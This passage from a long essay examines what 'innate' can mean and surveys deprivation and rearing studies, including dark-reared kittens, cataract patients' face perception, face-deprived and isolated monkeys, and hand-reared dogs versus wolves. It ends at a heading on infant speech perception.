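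Several philosophers have tried to defend a single meaning of "innate." André Ariew identifies innateness with environmental canalization, the embryologist C. H. Waddington's term for the buffering of development against changes in the surroundings. Waddington pictured development as a ball rolling down a landscape of valleys, where a deeper valley makes the ball harder to knock off course. On Ariew's account, innateness comes in degrees. Of three birds, song is most innate in the one that sings normally after growing up in silence, less innate in the one that needs to hear some song, and least innate in the one that needs a tutor of its own species.

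This definition rightly treats typicality as evidence of innateness, not as innateness itself. Nearly everyone believes that water quenches thirst, and nearly everyone carries similar gut bacteria, but few people would call either innate. But knowing that a trait is buffered against one influence reveals little about whether it is buffered against another. Griffiths and Edouard Machery point out that cowbird song is less sensitive than song-sparrow song to the singing of other males, but more sensitive than most sparrows' song to courtship with females. Which species' song appears more buffered therefore depends on the influence measured. Researchers may also wrongly assume that an influence they haven't tested has no effect. Few would have predicted, for example, that a mother rat's licking of her male pups affects their sexual performance as adults.

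Gottlieb reported in 1991 that muted duck embryos exposed to a hen's call could come to prefer it, but resisted doing so if they had also heard the mallard contact call. This adds a further complication, because here an experience produces the buffering that Ariew calls innateness.

Samuels counts a psychological trait as innate if psychology cannot explain how an individual acquired it, leaving the explanation to biology or some other science. This matches the ordinary contrast between innate and learned. It also seems to make a personality change after a brain injury innate, so Samuels adds that the trait must develop under conditions normal for the species. He then has to say which conditions are normal, and how far back in the species' history to look for them. Ariew notes in *Innateness*, however, that biologists usually contrast "innate" with "acquired", which covers more than learning.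 A language gained by swallowing a pill, if that were possible, would be acquired but not learned.

The kitten's visual cortex shows how these definitions treat the same facts differently. In any ordinary surroundings, the fibres from its two eyes reach their normal arrangement through cellular processes that are not learning in the usual psychological sense. Samuels's definition therefore seems to make the arrangement innate. Under Ariew's definition, the arrangement is well buffered against moving the kitten to a different house but poorly buffered against stitching one eye shut.

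Gualtiero Piccinini and Robert Northcott, in *Conceived This Way* (2018), define innateness as the degree to which factors inside an organism at its origin cause a trait. They argue that a rigorous measure of causal contribution makes the distinction between innate and acquired traits scientifically useful. Their definition doesn't rely on genes alone, but it still requires researchers to determine how much each cause contributes when the causes work together. Elliott Sober had earlier objected that a person's height can't be divided into inches from genes and inches from the environment. Researchers can meaningfully ask how much each contributes to differences between individuals, though the answer can change with the population and environments they compare.

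The psychologist Gary Marcus offered a more modest defence in *The Birth of the Mind* (2004). He described the newborn brain as prewired but not hardwired, meaning that genes help to organize it before experience and that experience can then revise it. On this view, a trait can be built in and still be changeable, which is compatible with Carmichael's salamander findings and with most of what Lehrman wanted. The weak point is the phrase "before experience", because a duckling hears duck calls in the egg while its brain is still being organized.

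### Whether "experience-expectant" escapes the objection

The idea of experience-expectant development avoids Lehrman's main criticism of Lorenz because it explicitly allows that an evolved, species-typical capacity can depend on experience. It also discourages the assumption that a typical trait must be fixed. An earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry attributes to Lehrman the view that no single pattern of interaction with the environment distinguishes evolved traits from others. Development that relies on near-universal input is one of several such patterns.

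In kittens, the surplus of synapses depends partly on seeing. Treating the surplus as the innate design, and light or sound as an outside addition that completes it, overlooks this and restores the old division between innate and acquired under a new name. Researchers also cannot find the design by removing all expected input, because the remaining structures need some of that input to develop. Darkness is itself a condition of development, so the brain of an animal raised in it is no closer to a pure expression of its genes than the brain of one raised in light.

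The category of expected experience also needs a boundary, since it would be odd to include the oxygen that every stickleback has had. One possible test is whether particular features of the input shape the result or the input merely lets development continue. The ducklings' calls shape the result, since they must have the right tempo. Visual input can do either. The distance between the eyes sets the value that depth perception uses, while some use of the retina may only keep it from wasting away. Lorenz discussed that second possibility and thought it "a matter of taste" whether to call the prevention of atrophy learning. Whichever label researchers choose, they still need to find out which features of the input matter.

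Elizabeth O'Neill has proposed that anyone who calls a trait innate should specify the environments in which it develops unchanged. Bateson's advice suggests that scientists who do this can then leave out the word "innate". A claim about expected input should be just as specific, naming the input, the capacity that depends on it, and the range of environments in which the dependence holds. For example, a claim could be that domestic mallard embryos in quiet incubators need to hear contact calls at about four notes a second, with normal variation, to prefer a mallard mother's call to a chicken's after hatching. Another laboratory could show this to be false, whereas "ducklings expect to hear their own calls" is too loose to test. The specific claim doesn't cover muted embryos in a nest, where the mother's calls might make up for the missing ones.

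## Animals and people deprived of sight, faces or companions

The deprivation experiments that Lorenz and his critics argued over mainly tested what an animal could do without a particular experience. Researchers can learn more if they later restore the missing input and compare the animal with others that never lost it. Starting or ending the deprivation at different ages shows when the input mattered, and following the animal afterwards shows how much it can recover.

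It is difficult to deprive an animal of sight without changing other parts of its life. Greenough and colleagues warn that raising animals in darkness can disturb their hormones, feeding and parents' behaviour, and in some species it damages the retina. Sewing the eyelids shut can lengthen the eye and make the animal short-sighted. Narrower deprivations are easier to interpret. Greenough and colleagues also describe an experiment in which cats grew up under a strobe light whose flashes were too brief to reveal any movement. The cats saw a series of still pictures, and far fewer cells than normal in their visual cortex responded to motion.

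Even within one area of the brain, experience can shape different properties of cells at different ages. Mitchell and Maurer (2022), in *Critical Periods in Vision Revisited*, describe an experiment by Nigel Daw and colleagues in which kittens used one eye to watch contours that all drifted in the same direction. The researchers then closed that eye, opened the other and reversed the drift. Most cortical cells came to respond mainly to the eye that was open last, but they preferred the direction of motion the kittens had seen first. By the time of the switch, the cells could still change their preferred eye but no longer their preferred direction.

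### Kittens raised in the dark

Accounts of the kitten experiments often give about four months as the age after which closing one eye has little effect. Hubel and Wiesel originally estimated the end of the third month, based on a single cat whose eye they closed at four months. They recorded from its cortex 16 months later, and it could have recovered during the long period when both eyes were open. Later studies found a slower decline. *Modification of Peak Plasticity Induced by Brief Dark Exposure* describes susceptibility as low by 12 to 16 weeks and negligible at about 10 months, while Mitchell and Maurer put the end at about a year. The evidence for the later ages is thin, with only four cats deprived at eight months, six at eight to nine months and four at a year.

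Darkness slows this timetable. In 1980 Max Cynader and Donald Mitchell reported that cats raised in total darkness were still sensitive to the closure of one eye at 6 to 10 months, when ordinary cats have only a little sensitivity left. George Mower and colleagues closed one eye for a fixed time at various ages and found that darkness slows both the rise in sensitivity and the later fall. Darkness that begins after six to eight weeks of normal vision also slows the fall.

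Sewing both eyelids shut does not cause this delay, even though it also removes patterned vision. Mitchell and Maurer conclude that the delay depends on the complete absence of light, and therefore of any activity that vision drives in the brain. Any light, even a glow through closed lids, seems to move the sensitive period along, but the cells seem to need patterns to develop normal responses. In a kitten with its lids sewn shut, the sensitive period therefore passes without the patterned vision the cells need.

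Darkness only partly delays the critical period, and the visual system deteriorates in the meantime. Some cells in animals that have never seen light still respond selectively to lines at particular angles, but *Enhancement of visual cortex plasticity by dark exposure* reports that long darkness gradually erodes this selectivity. Kittens that emerge from the dark at four months seem blind at first but can eventually reach normal acuity. Those that emerge at six, eight or ten months end up with progressively worse vision.

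### Reopening plasticity in adults

If early darkness can prolong the critical period, later darkness might reopen it. In adult rats, ten days of total darkness made the visual cortex vulnerable again to a three-day closure of one eye. It also restored much of the vision that rats raised with one eye closed had lost in that eye. Researchers also closed one eye of 30-day-old kittens for a week, then waited eight weeks, until vision in that eye had stopped improving. After the kittens spent ten days in the dark, the eye's acuity rose to normal in about a week.

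Darkness treatment fails in older cats. Mitchell and Maurer report that ten days of darkness abruptly stopped helping kittens at an age between 186 and 191 days. Gotou, Kameyama and colleagues (2021) note in *Dark Rearing Promotes the Recovery of Visual Cortical Responses* that in cats darkness improves vision through the weak eye but does not restore the depth perception that requires both eyes.

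Rats and mice may be poor guides to human recovery because they lose much less vision than primates do. Closing one eye throughout the vulnerable period lowers a mouse's acuity in that eye by about a third. In monkeys, an 18-month closure that began in the first five months of life lowered it by a factor of 90 to 165. Researchers have tried treating people with amblyopia, the weak vision that follows abnormal early input, with existing drugs that affect the molecules thought to restrain plasticity in mice. So far the drugs have not worked.

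Researchers still disagree about what these methods reopen. Transplanting immature inhibitory nerve cells into adult visual cortex can also restore sensitivity to eye closure, and the usual explanation is that maturing inhibition starts the critical period. Gorzek and Trachtenberg think inhibition instead consolidates the changes experience has made, and that a brief drop in inhibition allows new changes in both young and adult animals. They also object that the usual measure, the balance between the two eyes, doesn't predict how well an animal sees depth. A treatment could therefore restore this kind of plasticity without restoring useful vision.

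Human vision can still improve somewhat in adulthood. Seven adults born with cataracts in both eyes played a first-person shooting game for ten hours a week over four weeks. Most improved in acuity, contrast sensitivity and motion perception, and the gains were still present nine months later. None of these abilities reached normal levels, and depth perception did not improve. The players may have learned to attend better to poor visual signals, without the signals themselves improving. Ibrahimi and García-Martínez (2026), in *Amblyopia in 2026*, conclude that adults with amblyopia can improve with training, though results vary widely, and that plasticity declines gradually instead of switching off.

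Some of the ability that seems to be missing may be suppressed. Adults with amblyopia sometimes see much better through the weak eye after they lose the use of the good one, which suggests that the weak eye already had working connections. A failure to recover under ordinary conditions is therefore weak evidence that the brain never built the circuit.

### People born with cataracts

Researchers cannot ethically deprive a baby of sight, so they study babies born with a cataract in each eye dense enough to block all patterned vision. Surgeons remove the clouded lenses, and contact lenses then focus light on the retina. The deprivation lasts from birth until the first contact lens fitting, so researchers know its length in days.

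In *Early visual experience and face processing*, Le Grand, Mondloch and colleagues (2001) tested 14 such people, aged 9 to 21. They had gone without patterned vision for the first 62 to 187 days of life, 118 on average, and had been able to see for at least nine years since. On each trial they saw one face for a fifth of a second, then another, and judged whether the two were the same. The researchers had slightly moved the eyes and mouth in one set of faces and replaced them with someone else's in the other.

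| Upright faces that differed in | Patients correct | Controls correct |
|---|---|---|
| Spacing of features | 62% | 81% |
| Shape of features | 80% | 79% |

Guessing would give 50 per cent, so the patients' advantage over chance on spacing was less than half that of the controls. Poor eyesight doesn't explain the result well, because the patients did as well as the controls on the shapes of features, and their scores were unrelated to their acuity. Longer deprivation didn't go with worse scores either. Two months without patterned vision seemed to do about as much harm as six, though 14 patients are too few to rule out a modest difference.

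A second experiment gave stronger evidence because the patients did better than people with normal sight. When the top half of one face sits on the bottom half of another, most viewers see a single new face and struggle to judge the top half alone. Sliding the halves apart makes the task easier. Le Grand, Mondloch and colleagues tested 12 patients with this illusion in *Impairment in Holistic Face Processing Following Early Visual Deprivation* (2004). The patients had missed their first 3.2 to 6.2 months of patterned vision. When two faces shared a top half, controls recognized the match 56 per cent of the time with the halves aligned and 86 per cent with them apart. Patients scored 76 per cent either way, so they beat the controls by 20 points on aligned faces. Low motivation or generally bad vision is unlikely to explain that advantage. The illusion was absent in all 12 patients, including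 the one with the shortest deprivation, although some of the ability to process faces as wholes may return in adulthood.

Early visual deprivation affects some face skills more than others. Geldart, Mondloch and colleagues (2002), in *The effect of early visual deprivation on the development of face processing*, tested 17 patients who had missed at least their first seven weeks of patterned vision. The patients matched facial expressions, gaze direction and the lip shapes of speech normally, but had trouble recognizing the same person when the head was turned. Patients who match expressions normally may still perceive them differently. Gao, Maurer and Nishimura (2013), in *Altered representation of facial expressions after early visual deprivation*, asked adults how similar various expressions looked. The judgements of people with normal sight reflected how pleasant and how aroused each face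 seemed, but arousal had no obvious influence on the patients' judgements.

Newborns see poorly, and a two-month-old can't perform the spacing task, so the deprivation damages an ability the child wouldn't have shown until years later. Maurer and her colleagues call this a sleeper effect. Visual acuity shows the same pattern after a cataract in one eye. With early treatment and extensive patching of the good eye, a child can have normal acuity at 12 months but fall behind from about age two as other children continue to improve. A study that followed these children for only a year would miss the deficit.

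The replacement lenses are a possible confound because they focus at only one distance and leave a mild, lifelong blur. Mitchell and Maurer doubt that this explains much. Monkeys that wore an opaque contact lens from birth, then a lens with several focal distances, could reach normal acuity. Children whose cataracts developed after about six months received the same treatment as the others but had normal sensitivity to large-scale motion.

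These cases show that early patterned vision matters for face perception, but they can't show that a baby needs to see faces, because a cataract blocks everything else too. Early cataracts also impair motion perception. People who had them in both eyes needed motion signals nearly five times as strong as normal to judge the overall direction of moving dots. A cataract in one eye raised this threshold by a factor of only 1.5, although it damages acuity more. Brain scans of people who had cataracts in both eyes show that sounds activate part of the visual cortex, as they do in people blind from birth. This suggests that other senses may begin to use the area while it has no visual input, and that one working eye may be enough to prevent this.

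### Monkeys that never saw a face

Researchers have raised monkeys that could see normally but never saw a face, to separate the effects of seeing faces from those of seeing other patterns. The two best-known experiments seem to contradict each other.

Yoichi Sugita (2008), in *Face perception in monkeys reared with no exposure to faces*, took ten infant Japanese macaques from their mothers soon after birth. People in flat masks that hid their features looked after them for 6, 12 or 24 months. When the monkeys then saw photographs, they preferred faces to objects and could tell human faces apart as well as monkey faces. Sugita next let each monkey see either real human faces or real monkey faces for a month. Afterwards the monkeys easily told apart faces of the kind they had seen but had marked difficulty with the other kind. Human infants undergo a similar narrowing in their first year.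 In Sugita's monkeys it seems to have been delayed until they first saw faces, up to two years after birth, much as rearing kittens in darkness delays their sensitive period.

For *Seeing faces is necessary for face-domain formation* (2017), Michael Arcaro, Margaret Livingstone and colleagues raised three rhesus macaques with carers who wore welding masks, and compared them with four that saw faces normally. Adult macaques have small regions in the temporal lobe, called face patches, that respond more strongly to faces than to other things. Brain scans showed face patches in the control monkeys but not in the three deprived ones. The rest of the deprived monkeys' visual system looked much more normal, with the usual map of the visual field and regions that responded to other categories, such as hands. They also showed no preference for looking at faces, and looked more at hands instead.

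Sugita's results conflict less with the finding of missing face patches than they first appear to. He tested behaviour and did not scan his monkeys' brains, so he couldn't know whether they had face patches. A monkey might tell two faces apart with general-purpose vision, as the cataract patients do when they compare the shapes of noses and mouths, so both findings could be correct.

The looking results do conflict, however, possibly because the tests differed. Sugita's monkeys chose between a face and an object, whereas Arcaro's looked freely at pictures that could include hands as well as faces. Hands had fed and held the deprived monkeys every day, so the monkeys' interest in hands may have outweighed a weak initial attraction to faces. Another possible explanation is that faces attracted Sugita's monkeys because of some general feature, such as strong contrast in the upper half, that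 his comparison objects lacked. The studies also used different species, and three deprived monkeys is a very small sample. A direct test would show both kinds of picture to the same face-deprived animals.

Arcaro's team explained the patches without any inborn template for faces. They proposed that a young monkey looks most at whatever matters in its surroundings, and that the map of the visual field it has at birth determines where in the cortex this repeated input arrives and a patch forms. If they are right, the brain's readiness for faces consists of an ordinary visual map and a tendency to look at important things, and face patches develop because faces are almost always present. Sugita's results suggest a more specific starting preference. On either view, experience specializes the system.

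### Monkeys raised alone

Harry Harlow and his colleagues at the University of Wisconsin used the same method to study the effects of growing up without companions. *Total social isolation in monkeys* (1965) describes infant rhesus monkeys that lived from birth in closed steel chambers, where they saw no other animal or human. After 3, 6 or 12 months, the researchers moved pairs of these monkeys to a playroom with pairs of control monkeys of the same age.

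- **Three months.** The monkeys emerged in a state of shock, clutching themselves and rocking. One of the six refused to eat and died within days, and a second survived only because the staff force-fed it. The others soon learned to play with their age-mates.
- **Six months.** The monkeys hardly interacted with the controls, even after months of daily sessions. What little play they managed was mostly with each other.
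- **Twelve months.** The monkeys showed almost no social behaviour. The researchers stopped the sessions after ten weeks because the controls were attacking them.

Isolation did much less harm to the monkeys' ability to learn laboratory problems, once they had got used to the testing. Monkeys isolated during their second six months, after seeing other monkeys during their first six, adjusted to companions far better than those isolated from birth. The early damage looked permanent, and for several years many people took the work as proof of a critical period for social life.

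Stephen Suomi and Harlow overturned that reading in *Social rehabilitation of isolate-reared monkeys* (1972). Earlier attempts at rehabilitation had paired isolates with monkeys of their own age, who attacked them or tried to play in ways they couldn't return. Suomi and Harlow instead chose normally raised three-month-old females, an age at which monkeys still cling more than they fight. Four males that had spent their first six months alone met these females regularly. The females clung to them, and the isolates gradually stopped rocking and began to cling back, then to play. After about six months, their behaviour was hard to distinguish from that of their companions.

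Melinda Novak and Harlow then studied four monkeys that had been isolated for longer, in *Social recovery of monkeys isolated for the first year of life* (1975). Before any contact, they let the isolates get used to their new surroundings and watch younger monkeys, with control over how much they saw. These isolates also acquired most of the normal range of social behaviour. Novak and Harlow concluded that the results did not support a critical period for socialization in rhesus monkeys.

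The first months of a monkey's social life are therefore a sensitive period by the definitions used for vision. Each experiment had only four isolated monkeys, so the size of the recovery is uncertain, but even a few clear recoveries show that recovery is possible. They don't show that the monkeys would later have mated or raised young normally. In other work from Harlow's laboratory, many females raised without mothers or companions neglected or attacked their first infants, though some treated later ones better.

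Recovery also depended on the kind of company. Isolates placed with monkeys their own age had plenty of social contact but hardly improved. Younger monkeys that clung to them helped more, providing contact closer to what an infant normally gets, at a pace the isolates could manage. Whether later experience can repair a loss may therefore depend as much on the kind of experience as on the learner's age, so one failed attempt is weak evidence that repair is impossible.

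### Zero input and ordinary variation

Comparing no input with normal input shows whether a capacity needs the input, but not how much it needs. Social behaviour might need only a little company and gain nothing from more, or it might improve steadily with each extra hour. Harlow's monkeys would have looked the same either way, because they had no company. His groups differed only in how long they were isolated, so they provide no evidence about whether a very attentive monkey mother raises a more sociable infant than an ordinary one.

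The cataract studies have the same limit, because even a baby carried on its mother's back all day sees edges, movement and some faces, while a baby with dense cataracts sees no patterns. The studies also don't establish how long a baby can safely go without seeing patterns. The least-deprived person in the 2001 study had missed 62 days, so the study doesn't show whether missing two or three weeks would have done any harm.

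Total isolation also removes many things at once. Harlow's chambers deprived monkeys of a mother, playmates, warmth, touch and most of what there is to look at. The recoveries suggest that contact and play with young companions can make up for much of the loss, but they do not show that a lack of contact and play caused the harm. To learn which inputs mattered, researchers would have to remove them one at a time or supply them in different amounts.

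Results from one species may not hold for another. Pallas (2017), in *The Impact of Ecological Niche on Adaptive Flexibility of Sensory Circuitry*, argues that an animal's way of life affects how much its senses depend on early experience. Species whose young are born helpless, or that live underground or are active at night, may rely more on activity the nervous system generates on its own, because their young see little at first. Most evidence about vision comes from a few laboratory species, and the evidence about isolation comes mainly from rhesus monkeys.

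## Dogs and wolves raised by people

Harlow's steel chambers deprived monkeys of all social contact, but an experiment published four years earlier deprived puppies only of contact with people. For *Critical period in the social development of dogs* (1961), Daniel Freedman, John King and Orville Elliot kept litters with their mothers in fenced one-acre fields from 2 to 14 weeks of age. They brought most of the pups indoors for a single week, at different ages, played with them, and then returned them to the fields.

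CattleDog Publishing's *Puppy Behavior* describes the experiment in more detail. There were five litters of cocker spaniels and three of beagles. Twenty-nine pups had their week at 2, 3, 5, 7 or 9 weeks of age, in three half-hour sessions a day, which adds up to about ten and a half hours of human company. Five more pups had none. The pups' first reactions to a person lying still in a room changed quickly with age:

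| Age at the start of the week | Reaction to the person |
|---|---|
| 2 weeks | Too immature to do much |
| 3 weeks | Pawed, climbed on and mouthed the person for most of the ten minutes |
| 5 weeks | Wary at first, playing by the end of the first session |
| 7 weeks | Frightened at first, playing by about the third day |
| 9 weeks | Frightened at first, playing by about the fourth day |

The main tests began at 14 weeks and lasted two weeks, during which all the pups met people daily. At the end, only the five controls still scored significantly lower when people handled them. They were harder to train to a lead than pups socialized at 5, 7 or 9 weeks. When harnessed and exposed to threats, a loud noise and mild electric shocks, the controls froze more and had faster heartbeats than pups socialized at 7 weeks. The researchers socialized one control for another three months, but it improved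 little.

Freedman and his colleagues thought pups were most receptive in their seventh week. According to *Why you need to socialize your puppy* (2016), they thought the critical period for bonding with people began at about 2½ weeks and ended somewhere between 9 and 13 weeks. Scott and Fuller's *Genetics and the Social Behaviour of the Dog* (1965) put the *socialization period* at 3 to 14 weeks. This is when a young animal readily forms social bonds with the individuals and species it meets.

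The experiment is good evidence that receptiveness changes with age, since fear of a stranger rose steadily from the third week to the ninth. It is much weaker evidence that the period is critical in the strict sense. Freedman and colleagues concluded that pups without human contact before 14 weeks could never form normal relationships with people, but this relies on five controls, only one of which got more than two weeks of remedial contact. Harlow's isolated monkeys also seemed beyond help until someone tried a different kind of companion. A smaller problem is that some of the apparent effect of age could be forgetting, because a pup socialized at 2 weeks went about eleven weeks without people before its tests, while one socialized at 9 weeks went about four.

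Unlike studies of total isolation, the experiment gives some indication of how much contact a pup needs. Ten and a half hours of play at the right age were enough to bring a pup up to the level of the others on the handling test.

The timetable varies between breeds. Fox and Stelzner (1966), in *Behavioural effects of differential early experience in the dog*, cite two long-term studies in which some breeds suffered more from isolation than others, and Morrow and colleagues (2015) suggest that the development of fear also varies considerably between breeds. Dogs seem to recover more easily from a lack of early contact with other dogs than with people. Puppies raised without other dogs, or with cats, behaved oddly towards dogs at first but normally after one or two weeks with them. Wolf pups recovered in a similar way. In both animals, an interest in their own species may therefore develop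 despite a lack of early contact, while an interest in people depends more on when they first meet them.

### One upbringing for two species

Freedman's design holds inheritance roughly fixed and varies the timing of one input, so it can't explain why a dog's socialization period is open to humans. To study that, researchers give dogs and wolves the same upbringing, so that any remaining difference should come from what the animals inherited. Hand-reared wolves have since become an analogy in arguments about AI, but the comparisons between dogs and wolves are harder to interpret than the analogy makes them seem.

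Raising dogs and wolves in the same way is difficult. Zimen (1987) set out to compare wolves, dogs and their hybrids soon after Scott and Fuller's book appeared, but didn't report his results for years because social and environmental conditions, which he could hardly control, influenced the animals so strongly. Hand-rearers also have to take wolf pups from their mothers before the pups' eyes open, or socialization with people tends to fail.

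Gácsi, Topál and colleagues in Budapest made the most intensive attempt. Their 2005 paper, *Species-Specific Differences and Similarities in the Behavior of Hand-Raised Dog and Wolf Pups*, describes 13 wolves and 11 mongrel dogs, each with its own human foster parent from the age of four to six days. The foster parents bottle-fed the pups, slept beside them, and carried them in a pouch to university classes and on public transport.

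At 3, 4 and 5 weeks, each pup spent five minutes alone in a box and then five minutes in a room with its caregiver and something else, such as a bottle of milk, an unfamiliar woman or an adult dog. A woman the pup already knew lifted it out of the box and picked it up at the end. None of the dogs growled at her or tried to bite her in 99 encounters, but nine of the 13 wolves did, in 29 of the wolves' 112 encounters. Eight wolves and one dog also tried to avoid her, though the groups were too small for the difference to be statistically significant at any single age.

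The two species were similar in other ways. They were equally active, and both either preferred their caregiver or showed no preference. At five weeks, however, the wolves no longer preferred the caregiver when the alternative was an adult dog, and the dogs' preference weakened when the alternative was another human. By then the dogs were also looking at human faces more often.

The researchers tried to remove this last difference through training. They gave three dogs and four wolves a piece of food each time the animal made eye contact with a person who sat beside a plate of meat. At nine weeks, the two species did equally well in the first minute. By the fourth minute, the dogs were looking at the person's face much more, while the wolves mostly kept staring at the plate. Seven animals are too few for firm conclusions, and longer training might have worked.

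### Attachment to a caregiver

Mary Ainsworth designed the Strange Situation to study how human infants relate to a parent. The parent and a stranger take turns leaving and re-entering an unfamiliar room, and observers record whether the infant seeks out the parent when upset and explores more freely when the parent is there. In *Attachment to humans*, Topál, Gácsi and colleagues (2005) ran a version of it with the Budapest animals at 16 weeks and added a group of ordinary pet puppies. Both groups of dogs responded more to their owner than to a stranger, but the wolves did not. The dogs raised with round-the-clock human care behaved much like the pets. The team inferred that domestication had changed the dog's attachment system.

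In *Human‐directed attachment behavior in wolves suggests standing ancestral variation for human–dog attachment bonds*, Hansen Wheat, Larsson and colleagues (2022) tested ten wolves and twelve Alaskan huskies at 23 weeks and got a different result. A team of caregivers had raised both species under the same protocol from the age of ten days. Both wolves and dogs greeted a familiar woman more than a stranger, touched her more, followed her more when she left, and explored more in her presence. The wolves paced during the test, but less when the familiar woman returned. They crouched only when the stranger was in the room.

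The difference might come from what happened before the earlier test. Hansen Wheat and her colleagues point out that the Budapest wolves had moved to an animal park up to two months beforehand, while the dogs still lived with their caregivers. The Budapest group reports that the wolves moved at four months, about the age of testing, but also that full-time care lasted two to four months. Some of the wolves may well have been tested after a long interruption in full-time care.

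Gácsi, Miklósi and Topál (2023), in *Comment on “Human‐directed attachment behaviour in wolves”*, raised several objections of their own:

- The test room was familiar to the animals, though the procedure relies on a strange place to cause mild stress.
- One woman served as the attachment figure for every animal, and none had a caregiver of its own.
- All twelve dogs came from two litters of one unusual type of sled dog.
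- The wolves feared the stranger, which could by itself explain why they preferred the woman they knew.

The first objection is stronger for the dogs than for the wolves, since the wolves' pacing shows they were stressed anyway. The last objection is harder to answer, because an animal that fears one person will favour the other even if it isn't attached to her. Lenkei, Újváry and colleagues (2020) partly answer it in *Adult, intensively socialized wolves show features of attachment behaviour to their handler*. Adult hand-reared wolves showed more stress and contact-seeking when their handler left than when an unfamiliar person did, and a wolf that merely feared strangers would have little reason to miss its handler.

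Gácsi and colleagues accept that intensively socialized young wolves form an affectionate bond with the person who raises them, but deny that this bond meets all the criteria for attachment. The dispute is now partly about how strict those criteria should be, and Topál's original result no longer supports the claim that wolves cannot bond with humans. The finding that dogs and wolves treat strangers differently has held up much better.

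### Following a pointing hand

Salomons, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Cooperative Communication with Humans Evolved to Emerge Early in Dogs*, tested 44 dog and 37 wolf puppies between 5 and 18 weeks old. They gave the wolves more human contact so that the wolves would have the advantage if social skill came from practice. Popular Science's *Puppies beat out young wolves in one important skill* reports that caretakers fed the wolf pups by hand and slept outside with them on mattresses. The dogs were still about 30 times as likely to approach a stranger and five times as likely to approach someone they knew. In another task, an experimenter hid food in one of two bowls and indicated the correct bowl by pointing or with a marker, and the dogs chose correctly more often than the wolves.

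Hansen Wheat, van der Bijl and Wynne (2022), in *Rearing condition and willingness to approach a stranger explain differences*, reanalysed the pointing data and disputed the original explanation. Eighteen of the 31 dogs had already moved into human homes when tested, and only these older dogs clearly outperformed the wolves. A pup's willingness to approach a stranger also predicted its score as well as its species did. The measure of fit (lower is better) was 404.25 for willingness alone, 404.75 for species alone and 405.55 for both together, which is too close to favour any of the three.

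In their answer, Salomons, Smith and colleagues (2023), in *Response to Hansen Wheat et al*, looked separately at 13 dog puppies that still lived with their littermates, and compared them with 13 wolves aged about 12 weeks:

| Cue | Young dogs correct | Older wolves correct |
|---|---|---|
| Pointing | 70.5% | 57.7% |
| Marker | 85.9% | 56.4% |

Guessing would give a score of 50 per cent. The marker result is strong. The pointing result is only just statistically significant, and would not be in an ordinary two-sided test; the researchers tested only for a difference in the direction they had predicted. Fear of the experimenter is not a good explanation for the wolves' wrong choices, unless it distracted them from the gesture. Salomons and colleagues note that both bowls were the same distance from the experimenter, so a shy pup had to approach just as closely to choose wrongly as to choose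 correctly. The wolves had also done as well as the dogs on a memory test with the same layout.

The Budapest group's results suggest that the type of gesture matters. In *Explaining Dog Wolf Differences in Utilizing Human Pointing Gestures*, eight-week-old wolves struggled and bit the handler more than dogs did and took longer to make eye contact, yet they did as well as dogs when the experimenter pointed from close to the bowl. At four months, the dogs did much better than the wolves when the experimenter pointed briefly from further away. A small inherited difference in attention could lead to a larger difference in skill over those two months, because a pup that watches faces gets more practice at reading people.

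All these samples are also selective. Salomons and her colleagues tried to test 49 wolves but had to drop 12 that were too nervous around unfamiliar people. The remaining wolves were presumably the boldest, so the real gap between dogs and wolves in approaching strangers is probably wider than the published one. Littermates also share genes and a nursery, so a dozen pups from two litters provide far fewer than a dozen independent observations.

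### Two weeks' difference in timing

A difference in timing could account for part of the gap between the species. For her doctoral research, Kathryn Lord tested every week how seven wolf pups and 43 dogs reacted to smells, sounds and sights (Lathrop, 2013, *Study may explain why wolves are forever wild*). The senses developed on the same schedule in both species, with smell working at about two weeks, hearing at four and sight at six. But wolf pups began to walk and explore at two weeks, and dogs at four. Lord takes the start of walking and exploring as the start of the socialization period, which HealthDay's *Why Dogs, Unlike Wolves, Can Be Tamed* (2013) describes as a four-week phase.

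On those figures, a wolf's period runs from about two to six weeks and a dog's from about four to eight. For the first half of its period, the wolf can smell but can hardly hear or see, and its sight matures as the period is closing. The dog can smell and hear from the start and can see for the second half. Sounds and sights that reach a wolf pup late are more likely to frighten it. If hand-reared wolves learned early on mainly how one person smelled, this might explain why they accept particular people but don't extend that trust to strangers.

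Seven wolves is a small sample, though, and other findings fit the account less well. Freedman's spaniels and beagles were already climbing over people at three weeks, and the Budapest wolves were no more active than the dogs at that age. Reports of when wolf pups become fearful range from four weeks to eight. Timing also seems a poor explanation for why some wolves bit a familiar woman when she picked them up. They may just have a lower threshold for aggression.

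If Lord is even partly right, dogs and wolves raised identically do not have identical experiences. Researchers can give both species the same caregiver from the tenth day of life, but a wolf exploring at three weeks learns about her mostly by smell, while a dog that starts exploring later also hears her and soon sees her. The species difference would still be inherited, but the animals would inherit a schedule for learning as well as a temperament. Selective breeding can apparently change such a schedule. As Gácsi and colleagues mention, Dmitry Belyaev's foxes, bred for tameness towards people, also had a longer period in which they could be socialized. Researchers could test Lord's proposal in wolves by recording when individual pups start to explore and following them to adulthood under the same care. If timing matters as Lord proposes, the late starters should grow up less afraid of strangers.

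## How infants' perception of faces and speech narrows

Human infants, like puppies, adjust early in life to those around them, and part of this change is in what they can tell apart. At six months, many infants can distinguish between unfamiliar foreign speech sounds and between unfamiliar monkey faces, but a few months later they often fail the same tests. Psychologists call this decline *perceptual narrowing*.

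### How to test a baby

Researchers can test what babies perceive before they can talk by observing where they look or when they turn their heads. Tests based on looking rely on babies' attraction to anything new. In a habituation test, the experimenter repeats a picture or sound until the baby loses interest, and then changes it. If the baby's interest revives, it has noticed the change. In a paired test, the baby looks at one face for a set time and then sees it next to a new one. The score is the share of looking time that goes to the new face, so 50 per cent means no preference.

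Researchers often test infants' speech perception with the conditioned head turn. The baby sits on a parent's lap and hears one syllable over and over. When the syllable changes, a toy animal to one side lights up or moves. The baby learns to turn towards the toy on hearing a change, and from then on the toy lights up or moves only after a correct turn. The parent listens to music through headphones so as not to give the answer away. Many versions include trials with no change, and the score is the average of two percentages: the change trials on which the baby turns and the no-change trials on which it stays still. A baby that turns on 60 per cent of change trials and 30 per cent of no-change trials scores (60 + 70) / 2 = 65 per cent. A baby that turns at random would score 50 per cent on average.

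An infant's failure on these tests is harder to interpret than a success. *Perceptual Narrowing During Infancy* (Maurer and Werker, 2014) mentions that twelve-month-olds told macaque faces apart after studying the first face for 40 seconds instead of the usual 20. The tests also exclude many babies. One experiment in *Infants Do Not Reliably Track When Bilingual Speakers Switch Languages* kept 20 ten-month-olds and excluded 19, mostly because they were fussy or never lost interest.

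### Hindi and Nthlakampx consonants

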